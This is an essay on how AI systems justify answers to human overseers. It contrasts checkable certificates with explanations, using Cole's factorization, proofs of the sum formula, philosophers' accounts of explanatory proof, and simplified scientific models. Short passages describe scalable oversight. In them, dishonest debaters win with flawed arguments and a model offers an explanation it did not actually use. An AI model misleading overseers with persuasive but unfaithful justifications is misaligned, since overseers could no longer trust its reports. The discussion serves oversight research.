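# Explanations and checkable certificates: how AI systems justify their answers to human overseers

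## Checking an answer and understanding it: the basic distinction

An AI system can support an answer by showing that it is correct or by explaining why it is correct. To show that it is correct, the system might supply a calculation anyone can repeat or a proof that a computer has checked line by line. Sometimes a single piece of text does both, and people seldom separate the two in everyday talk. Philosophers of mathematics have separated them for decades, because many proofs leave no doubt that a theorem is true but do not explain why. The distinction matters when the people responsible for accepting an AI system's answer could not have worked it out themselves, because they have little to judge it by except what comes with it.

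### A certificate and nothing else

One of the purest cases of checking without understanding dates from October 1903, when the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole read a short paper to the American Mathematical Society. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

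Given enough time, anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors by hand. But the factorization doesn't explain why the number can be factored or show how the factors were found.

According to a famous story by the mathematician E. T. Bell, Cole did the arithmetic on a blackboard without speaking and sat down to applause. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, points out that historians distrust most of Bell's anecdotes, and that Cole's published paper also describes how he searched for the factors. Cole used known facts about remainders to restrict the form that any factor could take, then sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers and found none. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which factors into (x − y)(x + y), and found 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783². A reader who only wants to know whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite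 can skip the search. Even a mistake in the sifting wouldn't matter, because the reader can check the answer by multiplying the two factors.

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had already announced that his calculations indicated that both 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 2⁸⁹ − 1 were composite. Lucas's method, as Cole remarks, does not yield factors, so a doubter had no product to check and could only repeat the computation. Corry describes how laborious such a computation could be for a larger number, 2¹²⁷ − 1. Lucas moved pawns on a board of 127 by 127 squares for an estimated 170 to 300 hours, went through the procedure once, and kept no permanent record of the intermediate results. He was right about that number and about 2⁶⁷ − 1, but wrong about 2⁸⁹ − 1, which a railroad employee named R. E. Powers found to be prime in 1911. Cole's factors proved in 1903 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was composite, but they left Lucas's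 claim about 2⁸⁹ − 1 unresolved.

### Two proofs of one formula

The sum of the first n whole numbers is n(n + 1)/2. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, sets out the standard proof by induction, a method that establishes a statement for 1 and then shows that it passes from each number to the next. For n = 1 the formula gives 1(2)/2 = 1, which is correct. Now suppose that it holds for some number k. Adding the next term, k + 1, written as 2(k + 1)/2 so that the fractions match, gives

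k(k + 1)/2 + 2(k + 1)/2 = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2

and this is the formula for k + 1. So it holds for 1, therefore for 2, therefore for 3, and so on without end.

The other proof pairs the terms. Wilhelm, in *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, gives it in a footnote. Call the sum S and write it twice, the second time backwards:

S = 1 + 2 + … + n

S = n + (n − 1) + … + 1

Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns, so 2S = n(n + 1). Halving gives the formula.

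Both proofs are valid, and they make the formula equally certain. Yet Wilhelm reports that people generally find the pairing proof more explanatory. It seems so because it shows where each part of the formula comes from: n + 1 is the total of a column, n is the number of columns, and the 2 is there because the list appears twice. The induction proof starts with the formula already given and uses algebra to confirm it. In *Sum of the first n positive integers*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Steiner (1999) complains that in elementary number theory one usually has to discover a theorem before one can prove it by induction. Lange quotes the education researcher Gila Hanna, who found the induction proof acceptable but denied that it shows why the sum is n(n + 1)/2.

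Lange also quotes two dissenters, the philosophers Philip Kitcher and James Robert Brown, who think that induction does explain. Brown suspects that the step from n to n + 1 characterizes the natural numbers better than any other feature, which would make the inductive proof the more insightful of the two. Philosophers also have rival theories of what makes the pairing proof explanatory, if it is. But the distinction between checking and understanding requires only that many competent readers report a difference between two proofs that are equally good as proofs.

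A proof checker such as Lean accepts either version of the proof, regardless of that difference. Lean is a language and program in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. In a Lean community (2025) discussion of how to prove this formula without induction, users pointed out that induction is one of Lean's basic building blocks, so even the pairing trick will rely on it somewhere.

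An argument can also improve understanding without proving anything. The sum of the first n squares is n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6, and induction proves that too. A blog post, Math with Bad Drawings' *elaborations upon a blasphemous course review* (2021), offers a rough argument instead: the n squares average close to n²/3, so their total should be roughly n³/3. The blogger finds that this deepens understanding but admits that it does not prove the formula. For n = 100, the estimate is about 333,333 and the true total is 338,350. The argument supports some wrong formulas just as well, such as n³/3 + n² + n/6, so it cannot by itself show that an answer is right. Checking n = 1 exposes the error, because that formula gives 1.5 instead of 1.

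### The overseer's problem

An *overseer* is the person who must accept, reject or grade an AI system's output, often without being able to produce it themselves. For example, a manager may have to approve a program that an AI system wrote in a language the manager cannot read. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the general situation in which human judges rate a model's outputs, the ratings serve as training signals, and the model knows more about the task than the judges do. The judges may be unable to tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Researchers call the problem of correctly rewarding behaviour that humans cannot efficiently judge "scalable oversight".

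People in this position can still judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or crispness, as UK AISI notes, even with no expertise of their own. But someone who wants to mislead them can produce these signals too. The same agenda describes early experiments with human debaters, in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with flaws that were hard to find.

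An overseer who cannot solve the problem independently depends on the *justification*, meaning anything shown with an answer to support it. Cole's product and the bare remark "I checked this twice" are both justifications. A *certificate* is evidence that lets a fixed procedure confirm that an answer is correct, whether or not the evidence shows why. Cole's two factors are a certificate, and the procedure is multiplication.

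Whether a certificate deserves trust depends on the procedure used to check it. *Soundness* means that the procedure rarely or never accepts a false claim, whatever the prover (the party supplying the evidence) does. Checking that a number is composite by multiplying its proposed factors is sound, because no two whole numbers greater than 1 have a prime product. *Completeness* means that the procedure accepts a true claim when the prover is honest. Every composite number has factors, so an honest prover who presents them will pass. Both terms are standard in the theory of interactive proofs, where a checker questions a prover whom it has no reason to trust. Neither property makes certificates easy to find. Lucas, for example, was honest and correct in claiming that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, but he had no factors to present.

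A sound procedure can still mislead if it checks the wrong statement. A *specification gap* is a difference between the formal statement that was checked and the claim people meant. Suppose someone writes a checker for composite numbers but forgets to require that both factors be greater than 1. The checker then confirms only that two whole numbers multiply to N, so it accepts 1 × N for every prime N. An overseer who takes a pass to mean that N is composite will be wrong whenever N is prime, even though the arithmetic is correct.

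Explanations need a different pair of terms. *Felt understanding* is the reader's reported sense of having grasped something, such as "now I see where the 2 comes from". *Tested understanding* is what the reader can do afterwards, such as predict new cases, find errors or apply the idea elsewhere. Someone with tested understanding of the pairing proof can add up 5 + 8 + 11 + … + 50 by the same trick (sixteen columns of 55, halved, make 440) and explain why the trick fails for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, where the columns have different totals.

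Expert readers agree more than one might expect about which arguments feel explanatory, but their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because their judgments may partly reflect how an argument is presented. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, gave 38 research mathematicians pairs drawn from nine arguments for one statement about a cubic equation. Each mathematician chose twenty times which argument better explained why the statement holds, with instructions to disregard how any particular audience might receive it. When the researchers repeatedly split the group in half at random, the two halves' scores correlated at about 0.95. But the researchers considered two of the nine arguments to be the same argument, written once as a short narrative and once in two columns with more detail. The narrative scored 1.52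 and the two-column version −0.18. Under the researchers' statistical model, this gap means the narrative would win about 85% of direct comparisons. A visual proof of a kind that philosophers often cite as explanatory ranked second to last.

The study used easy proofs, with only one or two of each type, so the ranking may not hold for harder mathematics. The effect of presentation is harder to dismiss, because it appeared even though the mathematicians were told to ignore presentation. The study measured only their sense of understanding and did not ask them to do anything with the proofs afterwards.

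*Explanation* (Shah, 2024) summarizes a study that found a related split among 535 undergraduates. They distinguished the arguments they thought would earn the best mark from those they would adopt themselves, and they saw proofs in words as explanatory. Shah adds that a proof may be explanatory for one student but not another. If so, an overseer cannot rely on someone else's judgment that a text is illuminating in the way they could rely on someone else's multiplication.

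### Two things called "explanation"

So far "explanation" has meant an account of why a claim is true. In writing about AI, it often means an account of how the system came to make the claim. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) uses the word in this second sense, for a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. One of its examples is a bank's AI system that turns down a loan. If the explanation is that the applicant's income was too low, a higher income should change the decision. If changing only the applicant's race changes the decision, race played a part, whatever the stated reason was.

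*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues make a version of it measurable with three quantities: the truth y, the AI system's prediction ŷ, and the prediction ỹ that follows from the explanation. The explanation is faithful near a given case if ỹ and ŷ agree there and still agree when the input changes slightly. This comparison does not involve y, so a perfectly faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Faithful explanations are often useful because they can reveal the bad reason behind such an answer.

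An explanation can also show why an answer is right without describing how the model reached it. Suppose a language model has memorized the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 from its training text, answers 5,050, and then writes out the pairing argument as its working. The argument is an excellent explanation of why the answer is right, but the model didn't use it to get the answer. This doesn't matter to an overseer who only wants the sum, but one who wants to know whether the model will also get an unfamiliar sum right has learned much less than it seems.

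People's explanations can be unfaithful too. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call people "notoriously inaccurate" when they give reasons for a decision after the fact. They expected AI systems to do better, since designers can have a system store its inputs and intermediate steps exactly. That expectation is reasonable for the design they had in mind, a separate explanation system whose predictions anyone can compare with the AI system's own. It does not necessarily hold for a language model that writes its own explanation.

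### The comparison of 2017

The same paper compared explanation with two other ways of holding AI systems accountable, theoretical guarantees and statistical evidence. It considered theoretical guarantees the gold standard where people can fully formalize both the problem and the solution. Its main example was encryption, which people trust because of proofs, without asking for an explanation of a particular message. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought that most situations are hard to formalize this fully, which is a general form of the specification gap. Statistical evidence, such as a record of fewer incidents for an automatic landing system than for human pilots, can justify using a system but cannot be used to assign blame for a single decision. The paper considered explanation suited to the remaining problems, which are incompletely specified, with unclear objectives and inputs that may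 be wrong.

The 2017 scheme's guarantees apply to whole systems, whereas a certificate applies to one answer and can come from a system that nobody trusts. In that respect, a certificate requires less of the AI system. The paper also warns, in a point that applies to any overseer, that the person responsible may reject a better solution in favor of a worse one whose explanation is more appealing or easier to defend in court.

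Only evidence, not definitions, can show how often that happens and which kind of justification leads overseers to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Definitions also don't give a reader who feels convinced a way to detect an explanation that only persuades.

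## Philosophers' accounts of what makes a proof explanatory

A theory of explanatory proof could help readers tell insight from mere persuasion if it identified a feature they could look for. People have long wanted such a theory. *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (Lange, 2016) quotes the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, in which Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained that proofs by contradiction force people to agree without showing them why the result is true. The modern debate began with Mark Steiner's 1978 paper *Mathematical Explanation*.

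Some philosophers think that whether a proof is explanatory depends only on the proof itself. If so, an overseer could rely on an expert's judgment that a proof is explanatory. Others think that it depends on what the proof does for a particular reader.

### Explanation as a feature of the proof

Steiner started from the idea that people explain how a thing behaves by deducing its behaviour from its nature. He replaced "nature" with a *characterizing property*, defined as "a property unique to a given entity or structure within a family" (quoted in Mejía Ramos et al.). He held that an explanatory proof must make it evident that the theorem depends on this property. If a reader substitutes another member of the family, the theorem should fail or change, and the reader should be able to see how.

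One of Steiner's examples is a proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose √2 were a fraction a/b, so that a² = 2b². Every square has an even number of 2s in its prime factorization, so the left side has an even number of 2s and the right side an odd number, which is impossible. The same argument shows that √3 is irrational if a reader replaces 2 with 3 and counts 3s. It fails for 4, as it should, because √4 is a whole number.

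The pairing proof of the sum formula does well on this test. It works because the terms rise by a constant amount, which gives every column the same total. For the odd numbers 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1), each column adds up to 2n, so the sum is n². The proof fails for terms that double each time. Steiner called the pairing proof "more illuminating" than induction and thought inductive proofs usually cannot adapt in this way. An inductive proof has to state the formula before its main step, so changing the list of numbers does not produce the new formula.

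Lange found an inductive proof that does adapt to a related theorem. The product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6, and induction proves this starting from 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. For four numbers, the starting case becomes 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which gives the new theorem that the product is divisible by 24. Yet Lange does not think the inductive proof explains the original result. A better explanation is that any three consecutive numbers include at least one even number and exactly one multiple of 3.

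A proof can also explain a theorem even if it can't be adapted to prove other theorems. Lange gives the example of an isosceles trapezoid, whose left half mirrors its right half. Two crossing lines inside the figure have the same length, and the mirror symmetry explains why. A lopsided trapezoid lacks this symmetry, and switching to one does not turn the proof into a proof of something else. D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, adds that Steiner never said exactly what counts as a family or as adapting a proof. Most philosophers now reject Steiner's account as a general theory, though it may describe one way in which proofs explain.

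Philip Kitcher held that the best way to organize a field is to derive as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, with each pattern placing strict limits on the arguments that fit it. On his account, a proof is explanatory if it follows one of these patterns. It is unclear how the two proofs of the sum formula fare on this test. Induction covers far more theorems than pairing does, including the formula for the sum of squares, which pairing cannot prove. But the inductive pattern also places few limits on arguments, since any formula fits if its first case and inductive step can be proved.

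Lange objects that some of the most widely applicable patterns explain very little. Coordinate geometry can prove the trapezoid theorem, and many others, by turning every point into numbers and working through the algebra, but such a proof doesn't show that the symmetry is what matters. According to D'Alessandro, the philosopher Jamie Tappenden defends a version of Kitcher's idea in which the quality of the patterns counts for more than their number. That is more plausible, but it leaves open what makes a pattern good.

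### Lange's striking features

Lange's own account starts from the most striking feature of the result. Suppose a random number generator picks a number p uniformly between 0 and 1, and someone then takes a coin that lands heads with probability p and flips it 2,000 times. The chance of getting exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, and so is the chance of every other number of heads from 0 to 2,000. One proof uses calculus to average over all values of p, and after many steps the terms cancel to leave 1/2001. The mathematician Paul Zeitz, whose discussion Lange follows, says the calculation produces this value "magically".

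Zeitz's preferred proof uses the same generator to decide the flips. For each flip, the generator picks a new number, and the coin lands heads if that number is below p. The generator has then picked 2,001 numbers, including p, and the number of heads is how many of them are below p. Since all the numbers came from the same source, p is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, or in any other position, so every possible number of heads is equally likely. Lange considers the proof explanatory because it traces this striking evenness in the result to a similar evenness in the setup.

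Symmetry is only one feature that can stand out. On a calculator keypad with the digits 1 to 9, typing any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a number such as 123321. All sixteen of these numbers are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this, but makes it look like a coincidence. The explanatory proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. Writing out the six-digit number and collecting terms gives 1221(91a + 10d), and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. This proof treats all sixteen numbers in the same way, and the result was striking because it holds for all of them.

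The account also implies that some results have no explanation. The number e begins 2.718281828, with 1828 appearing twice in a row. Mathematicians can prove this by calculating e, but none of the usual formulas for e has any feature that resembles the repetition. Lange concludes that the repetition is a coincidence.

Lange applies the account to the sum formula by comparing the pairing proof with a clumsier version that writes the list only once and pairs its ends: 1 with n, 2 with n − 1, and so on. Each pair adds up to n + 1. If n is even, there are n/2 pairs, so the total is n(n + 1)/2. If n is odd, there are (n − 1)/2 pairs and the middle number, (n + 1)/2, has no partner. Adding everything up gives

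(n + 1)(n − 1)/2 + (n + 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2

Writing the list twice explains why the two calculations led to the same formula, because it treats odd and even n alike. In both cases the numbers balance around (n + 1)/2, whether or not that value is in the list.

Here the clumsy proof leaves the reader with a question that the better proof answers. So on Lange's account, whether a proof explains can depend on what the reader has just seen, and someone who presents a result can influence which proof looks like the explanation. Lange accepts this dependence on context, and says that extraterrestrials who noticed different features should regard different proofs as explanatory. But he denies that explanation is entirely subjective. Once a feature stands out, whether a proof uses a matching feature of the problem does not depend on the reader.

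One difficulty is that people sometimes find explanations they were not looking for. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, give the example of Euclid's lemma, by which a prime number that divides a product ab must divide a or b. For centuries this seemed a basic fact that needed no explanation. Mathematicians working in modern algebra then found other number systems in which it fails for numbers that cannot be broken into smaller factors. It made sense to ask why the lemma holds for ordinary whole numbers only after that discovery, and by then algebra already contained the answer.

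### Whether induction explains

Gila Hanna, an education researcher, drew the distinction with teaching in mind. *Proofs that prove and proofs that explain* appeared in 1989, and a 1990 article applies the distinction to the sum formula. D'Alessandro reports that she contrasted the inductive proof with a dot diagram, which she considered explanatory. In one such diagram, rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n dots form a staircase, and two staircases fit together into a rectangle of n by n + 1 dots. A teacher can trust either proof, so they can choose the one that shows the class why the formula is true.

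Hanna thought that inductive proofs in general do not explain, and a few small studies suggest that students agree. Other philosophers are just as confident that they do. In a 2009 paper, Lange tries to settle the matter with an argument that assumes very little about what explanations are. Its main assumption is that if one fact helps to explain another, the second cannot help to explain the first.

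The usual inductive proof of the sum formula starts at 1. If this proof explains the formula, then the case of 1 helps explain all the others, including the case of 5.

But a proof can also start at 5, where 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 and 5 × 6/2 = 15. The usual step upwards then takes care of 6, 7 and every larger number. For the smaller numbers the proof needs a step downwards. If the first k numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2, then taking away k leaves

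k(k + 1)/2 − k = k(k − 1)/2

which is the formula for k − 1. If this proof explains the formula, then the case of 5 helps to explain the case of 1.

Lange argues that the proof starting at 1 and the proof starting at 5 differ in no important way except their starting point, so either both explain the theorem or neither does. If both did, the theorem's truth for 1 would help explain its truth for 5, and the reverse would also hold. That would be circular, so neither proof explains the theorem. Almost any theorem with an ordinary inductive proof also has one that starts at 5, so Lange concludes that inductive proofs are generally not explanatory.

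Lange argues that whatever explains a general law also explains its instances. This is his reply to the possible objection that induction explains only the general formula and not the particular case of 5. For example, Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electric charges, explains the strength of the electric field around any long, straight charged wire, so it also explains the field's strength at a given distance from a particular wire.

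A stronger reply challenges the claim that both proofs explain or neither does. According to D'Alessandro, Alan Baker pointed out in 2010 that the proof starting at 5 has more separate parts than the usual one, and so may explain less. The usual proof could then explain the formula without circularity. Lange could answer that one additional step is a small difference. But in his 2016 paper he faults induction for treating the first case separately from all the others, which is an equally small difference.

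Another way to avoid the circle is to hold that 1 is more fundamental than the other whole numbers, perhaps because they are all built from it. Lange doubts this but admits that he has no argument against it. He also allows that the upward and downward steps together might explain the narrower fact that the formula cannot hold for some numbers and fail for others.

In 2016 Lange still thought that induction could not fully explain a result whose striking feature is that it covers every case alike. But because induction treats all cases but one in the same way, he now placed it between an explanation and a proof with no explanatory power. This seems more reasonable than his all-or-nothing conclusion of 2009. A rule that no proof using induction is explanatory would also be hard to limit to the proofs Lange had in mind, since in Lean even the pairing proof relies on induction.

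### Sceptics

Michael Resnik and David Kushner doubted in 1987 that any proof explains in its own right. On their view, as Lange describes it, calling a proof explanatory means only that it is the kind of proof a particular audience wants. This would be a problem for overseers, because an audience that wants reassurance would count a reassuring text as an explanation. Lange replies that people can want a proof without thinking it explains anything. For example, someone might want to see all sixteen keypad numbers divided by 37, and afterwards be even more curious about why they are all divisible by it.

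Resnik and Kushner also claimed that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining. Mejía Ramos and colleagues cite an analysis of research papers posted online between January and August 2009, which found that mathematicians use explanatory language about half as often as physicists do, so such language is not rare in mathematics. Mathematicians also sometimes start projects to find an explanation. In 2015 the Polymath Project, which organizes open collaborations online, set out to explain why an infinite sum cancelled to zero, after calculations had indicated that it did. The mathematician David Speyer gave an answer in 2016.

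In 2013, the philosopher Mark Zelcer wrote that he thought mathematicians mean something different by "explanation" from what scientists mean. Scientific explanations are closely connected with prediction and make events less surprising. Zelcer argued that mathematics involves no predictions and that its truths cannot be surprising because they could not have been otherwise. He suggested that mathematicians who call a proof explanatory may just be praising its style or its usefulness for teaching.

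The point about surprise is weak. The coin result could not have been otherwise, and Zeitz still called it "amazing". D'Alessandro notes that many theories of scientific explanation do not require prediction or surprise, and suggests that scientific and mathematical explanation may be two types of the same thing. Zelcer's suspicion is still useful, because a reader who praises a proof as explanatory may be responding to its style, and we cannot tell from the word alone.

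### Explanations that are not proofs

Most of this debate concerns proofs, but D’Alessandro argues that a theorem can also explain. In Lange’s example, the equation x³ + 6x − 20 = 0 has the solutions 2, −1 + 3i and −1 − 3i, where i is a square root of −1, and x² − 2x + 2 = 0 has the solutions 1 + i and 1 − i. In both equations, the solutions containing i come in pairs that differ only in the sign of the i term. The explanation is a theorem that this happens in every polynomial equation with real coefficients.

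Lange thinks a theorem can explain its instances only if it has a proof that treats them all alike. D'Alessandro thinks a theorem's explanatory power need not come from a proof. He points out that mathematicians sometimes judge that an unproved statement would explain a great deal if it were true, even when nobody has any idea what a proof would look like.

Lange also describes an explanation that does not prove the fact it explains. The derivative of a finite sum of functions equals the sum of their derivatives, but this can fail for infinite sums. Mathematicians explain the difference by pointing to where the proof for finite sums breaks down. That proof chooses the smallest of several positive numbers, and an infinite collection of positive numbers may have no smallest member. This shows only that the proof does not carry over, so separate evidence, such as a counterexample, is needed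 to show that the rule ever fails for infinite sums. An overseer given such an explanation would still need other evidence that the answer is right.

### Explanation as an effect on the reader

Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos and colleagues distinguish "ontic" accounts, on which a proof can explain a theorem even if it gives nobody any understanding, from "epistemic" accounts, on which it must give someone understanding to do so. Steiner's account is ontic. Matthew Inglis and Mejía Ramos, building on work by Daniel Wilkenfeld, defend an epistemic account on which explanations are simply things that produce understanding in an appropriate way.

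Inglis and Mejía Ramos describe understanding in terms of *schemas*, mental structures that let people handle many pieces of information as one. A strong chess player, for example, has a schema for a familiar opening that includes its main variations and the usual replies. In their account, a proof explains when it helps the reader form a well-organized schema and store it in long-term memory. It is more likely to succeed if it draws attention to the important information, connects with what the reader already knows, and divides the work between words and pictures. Characterizing properties and striking features can help, but they do not define explanation. The same proof may explain a theorem to an expert and not to a beginner.

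D'Alessandro and Lehet agree that explanation depends on understanding but think that schemas are the wrong test. The proof about keypad numbers explains why they are all divisible by 37, yet it leaves the reader knowing almost nothing else about them. A reader can also have excellent schemas without having an explanation. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof drew on a century of well-organized knowledge, but specialists still say they do not know why the theorem is true.

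D'Alessandro and Lehet propose that a piece of mathematics explains when it meets an *explanatory objective*. Such objectives include showing how a result fits into a wider theory, making it intuitive, showing what it depends on, and making sense of something surprising. The proof of the four-colour theorem does none of these things. Whether an explanation meets an objective is a matter of fact and doesn't depend on the reader's feeling of understanding, so a reader can accept a bad explanation or fail to recognize a good one.

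If either of these accounts is right, no output from an AI system is explanatory in itself. Suppose an AI system speeds up a program by replacing a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The pairing proof would help a student who wants to know where the formula comes from, but an overseer who has to approve the change needs to know whether the program will behave as before. For n = −3, a loop that adds nothing returns 0, but the formula gives 3. The pairing proof still explains the formula, but it does not show the overseer whether the program's behavior will change.

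In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, and can also find similar proofs and see how a person might have discovered this one. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line and still feel they have not fully understood it. Avigad applies the same standard to students, communities of researchers and neural networks, without asking how each produces the abilities.

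One of Avigad's examples shows how much the reader's background matters. If two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. A proof by school algebra multiplies out the brackets and rearranges the result:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

For 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², this gives 65 = 4² + 7². Avigad says the algebra leaves the result mysterious. The more enlightening proof uses complex numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The *norm* of such a number is a² + b², so every sum of two squares is a norm. Multiplying two of these numbers also multiplies their norms, so the product of two sums of squares is again a sum of squares. Avigad writes that this proof typically brings an "aha moment", but a reader who doesn't know complex numbers can check only the algebra.

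Induction also fares better under an account based on abilities. The pairing proof enables a reader to add up other evenly spaced lists, while the inductive proof teaches a method for testing a formula that someone else has supplied. An overseer who receives a formula from an AI system may need the second ability more. D'Alessandro and Lehet do not accept that understanding consists of abilities, but they agree that a person's abilities show it. On either view, a reader's success on a test of understanding is evidence that the explanation has worked.

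### What mathematicians' ratings can settle

The study by Mejía Ramos and colleagues, in which 38 mathematicians compared nine arguments for one statement, bears on several of these disputes. The statement was that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. The first 16 participants worked at the University of Auckland. The researchers then repeated the study with 22 mathematicians at Rutgers University, and the two groups' scores correlated at 0.91. Pure and applied mathematicians also agreed closely. In total they made 760 choices, from which the researchers calculated a score for each argument:

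| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Short narrative that factors the equation | 1.52 |
| One line that states the factorization | 1.23 |
| Substitution of x = y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction from assuming a third solution | 0.78 |
| Proof that no number except 1 and 4 fits the equation | 0.56 |
| The factoring argument in two columns, with more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Pictures of a cube reshaped into a block | −1.97 |
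| Computer approximation of the solutions | −2.70 |

Under the statistical model, an argument with score a beats one with score b with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so the proof by contradiction would beat the pictures about 94% of the time. This counts against the old complaint that proofs by contradiction do not explain and the common view that pictures do, although the study included only one example of each. The runner-up is close to a certificate because it states a factorization that the reader can check by multiplying out. For professional mathematicians, that may be all the explanation such an easy problem needs.

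The study's findings are also a problem for Lange's claim that there is nothing to explain unless some feature of a mathematical result stands out. His example was a routine integral, ∫₁³(x³ − 5x + 2)dx = 4, and the equation in the study does not look much more remarkable. Yet the mathematicians ranked the arguments consistently. Lange could reply that they were judging clarity rather than explanatory value, and the study cannot rule this out because they were not asked for their reasons.

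Neither ontic nor epistemic accounts explain all the results easily. If explanatory power belongs to the underlying argument, the narrative and two-column versions of the same argument should have scored about the same. If it depends on the reader, the close agreement between readers needs explaining. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suggest that the mathematicians had similar knowledge of such equations and may have imagined the same typical student. D'Alessandro and Lehet suggest that people with no particular objective look for general virtues such as transparency. Both suggestions came after the results, but the first can be tested, because it implies that mathematicians should agree less about harder or more specialized proofs.

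The method of comparison may also have contributed to the agreement. In an earlier study by Inglis and Andrew Aberdein, 112 mathematicians rated a single proof against a list of 20 adjectives, and the researchers found no evidence of strong agreement. "Explanatory" was not on the list, so the two studies do not conflict directly. Mejía Ramos and colleagues think people judge more consistently when they compare two things than when they rate one alone. An overseer often has only one explanation to judge.

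## Simplified explanations and the feeling of understanding

An explanation short enough for an overseer to read usually leaves something out and often contains statements that are strictly false. A *lossy explanation* leaves out or distorts part of what it explains in order to be short or clear. Doctors and engineers give such explanations every day, and scientists rely on them in their own work. Some leave the reader able to do more than before, while others leave only a feeling of understanding, and it can be hard for the reader to tell which has happened.

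### Useful falsehoods

The ideal gas law is a standard example of a falsehood that helps. It relates the pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T of a gas:

PV = nRT

Here n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. In the usual explanation, the molecules are points that take up no room and never attract or collide with one another. They only bounce off the walls, which produces the pressure. Squeezing the gas into half the space at the same temperature makes the molecules hit each patch of wall twice as often, so the pressure doubles.

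Real molecules take up room and attract one another, and in ordinary air each one collides with others billions of times a second. How much this matters depends on the question. At 27°C, one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) in a 25-litre container has a pressure of about one bar, roughly that of the atmosphere. The van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size and attraction of the molecules, differs from the ideal gas law here by only about 0.4%. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 50 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 40, which is much closer to the real pressure. At still higher pressures carbon dioxide turns into a liquid, which an ideal gas never does, so an engineer can't use the ideal gas law to find out whether a cylinder contains liquid.

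An explanation that ignores collisions between gas molecules can still show why halving the volume doubles the pressure, but it gives a badly wrong estimate of how long a smell takes to cross a room. Molecules move at about 500 metres per second, so without collisions they would cross a five-metre room in a hundredth of a second. With collisions, the smell would take hours or days to cross perfectly still air.

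Philosophers disagree about why such falsehoods help. Michael Strevens, in the 2008 book *Depth*, holds that a good explanation identifies the factors that make a difference to what it explains. On this view, physicists who assume that gas molecules never collide are telling their readers that collisions make no difference to the relation between pressure and volume. A trained reader therefore learns something true from the false assumption, but a reader who doesn't know the convention may conclude that the molecules really never collide.

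In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin argues that falsehoods can contribute to understanding in their own right, because a simplified model makes it easy to see a feature that it shares with the real thing. Elgin calls a falsehood "true enough" if its departure from the truth doesn't matter for the purpose at hand.

Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), points out that scientists also leave out things that matter a great deal. Biologists who study natural selection, for example, often treat a population as infinitely large. This removes the effects of chance, although chance can decide what happens in a small population. Potochnik thinks such models are acceptable because biologists want to understand one causal pattern among many, and often don't plan to add the others later.

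If Strevens is right that good simplifications leave out only what makes no difference, an expert can check each omission once and pass the explanation on to anyone. If Potochnik is right that they can also leave out major influences, the explanation is safe only for people who share the explainer's question. Potochnik's description seems closer to how people simplify in practice, and it leaves the overseer with more to check.

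Sometimes even the explainer doesn't know where an explanation stops working. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe a dice problem that Isaac Newton solved in the 1690s. Samuel Pepys had asked which was most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that the first was most likely. The probabilities are 66.5%, 61.9% and 59.7%.

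Newton also explained his answer in words, saying that someone who needs only one six can use any six that comes up, but someone who needs two gets nothing from a single six. This explanation sounds right even though it applies just as well to loaded dice, where it can give the wrong answer. If each die shows a six a quarter of the time, the chance of at least one six with six dice is 82.2%, and the chance of at least two with twelve is 84.2%. The support for Newton's answer came from his calculation, and the explanation in words only made readers feel they understood why it was correct.

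### The case against the feeling

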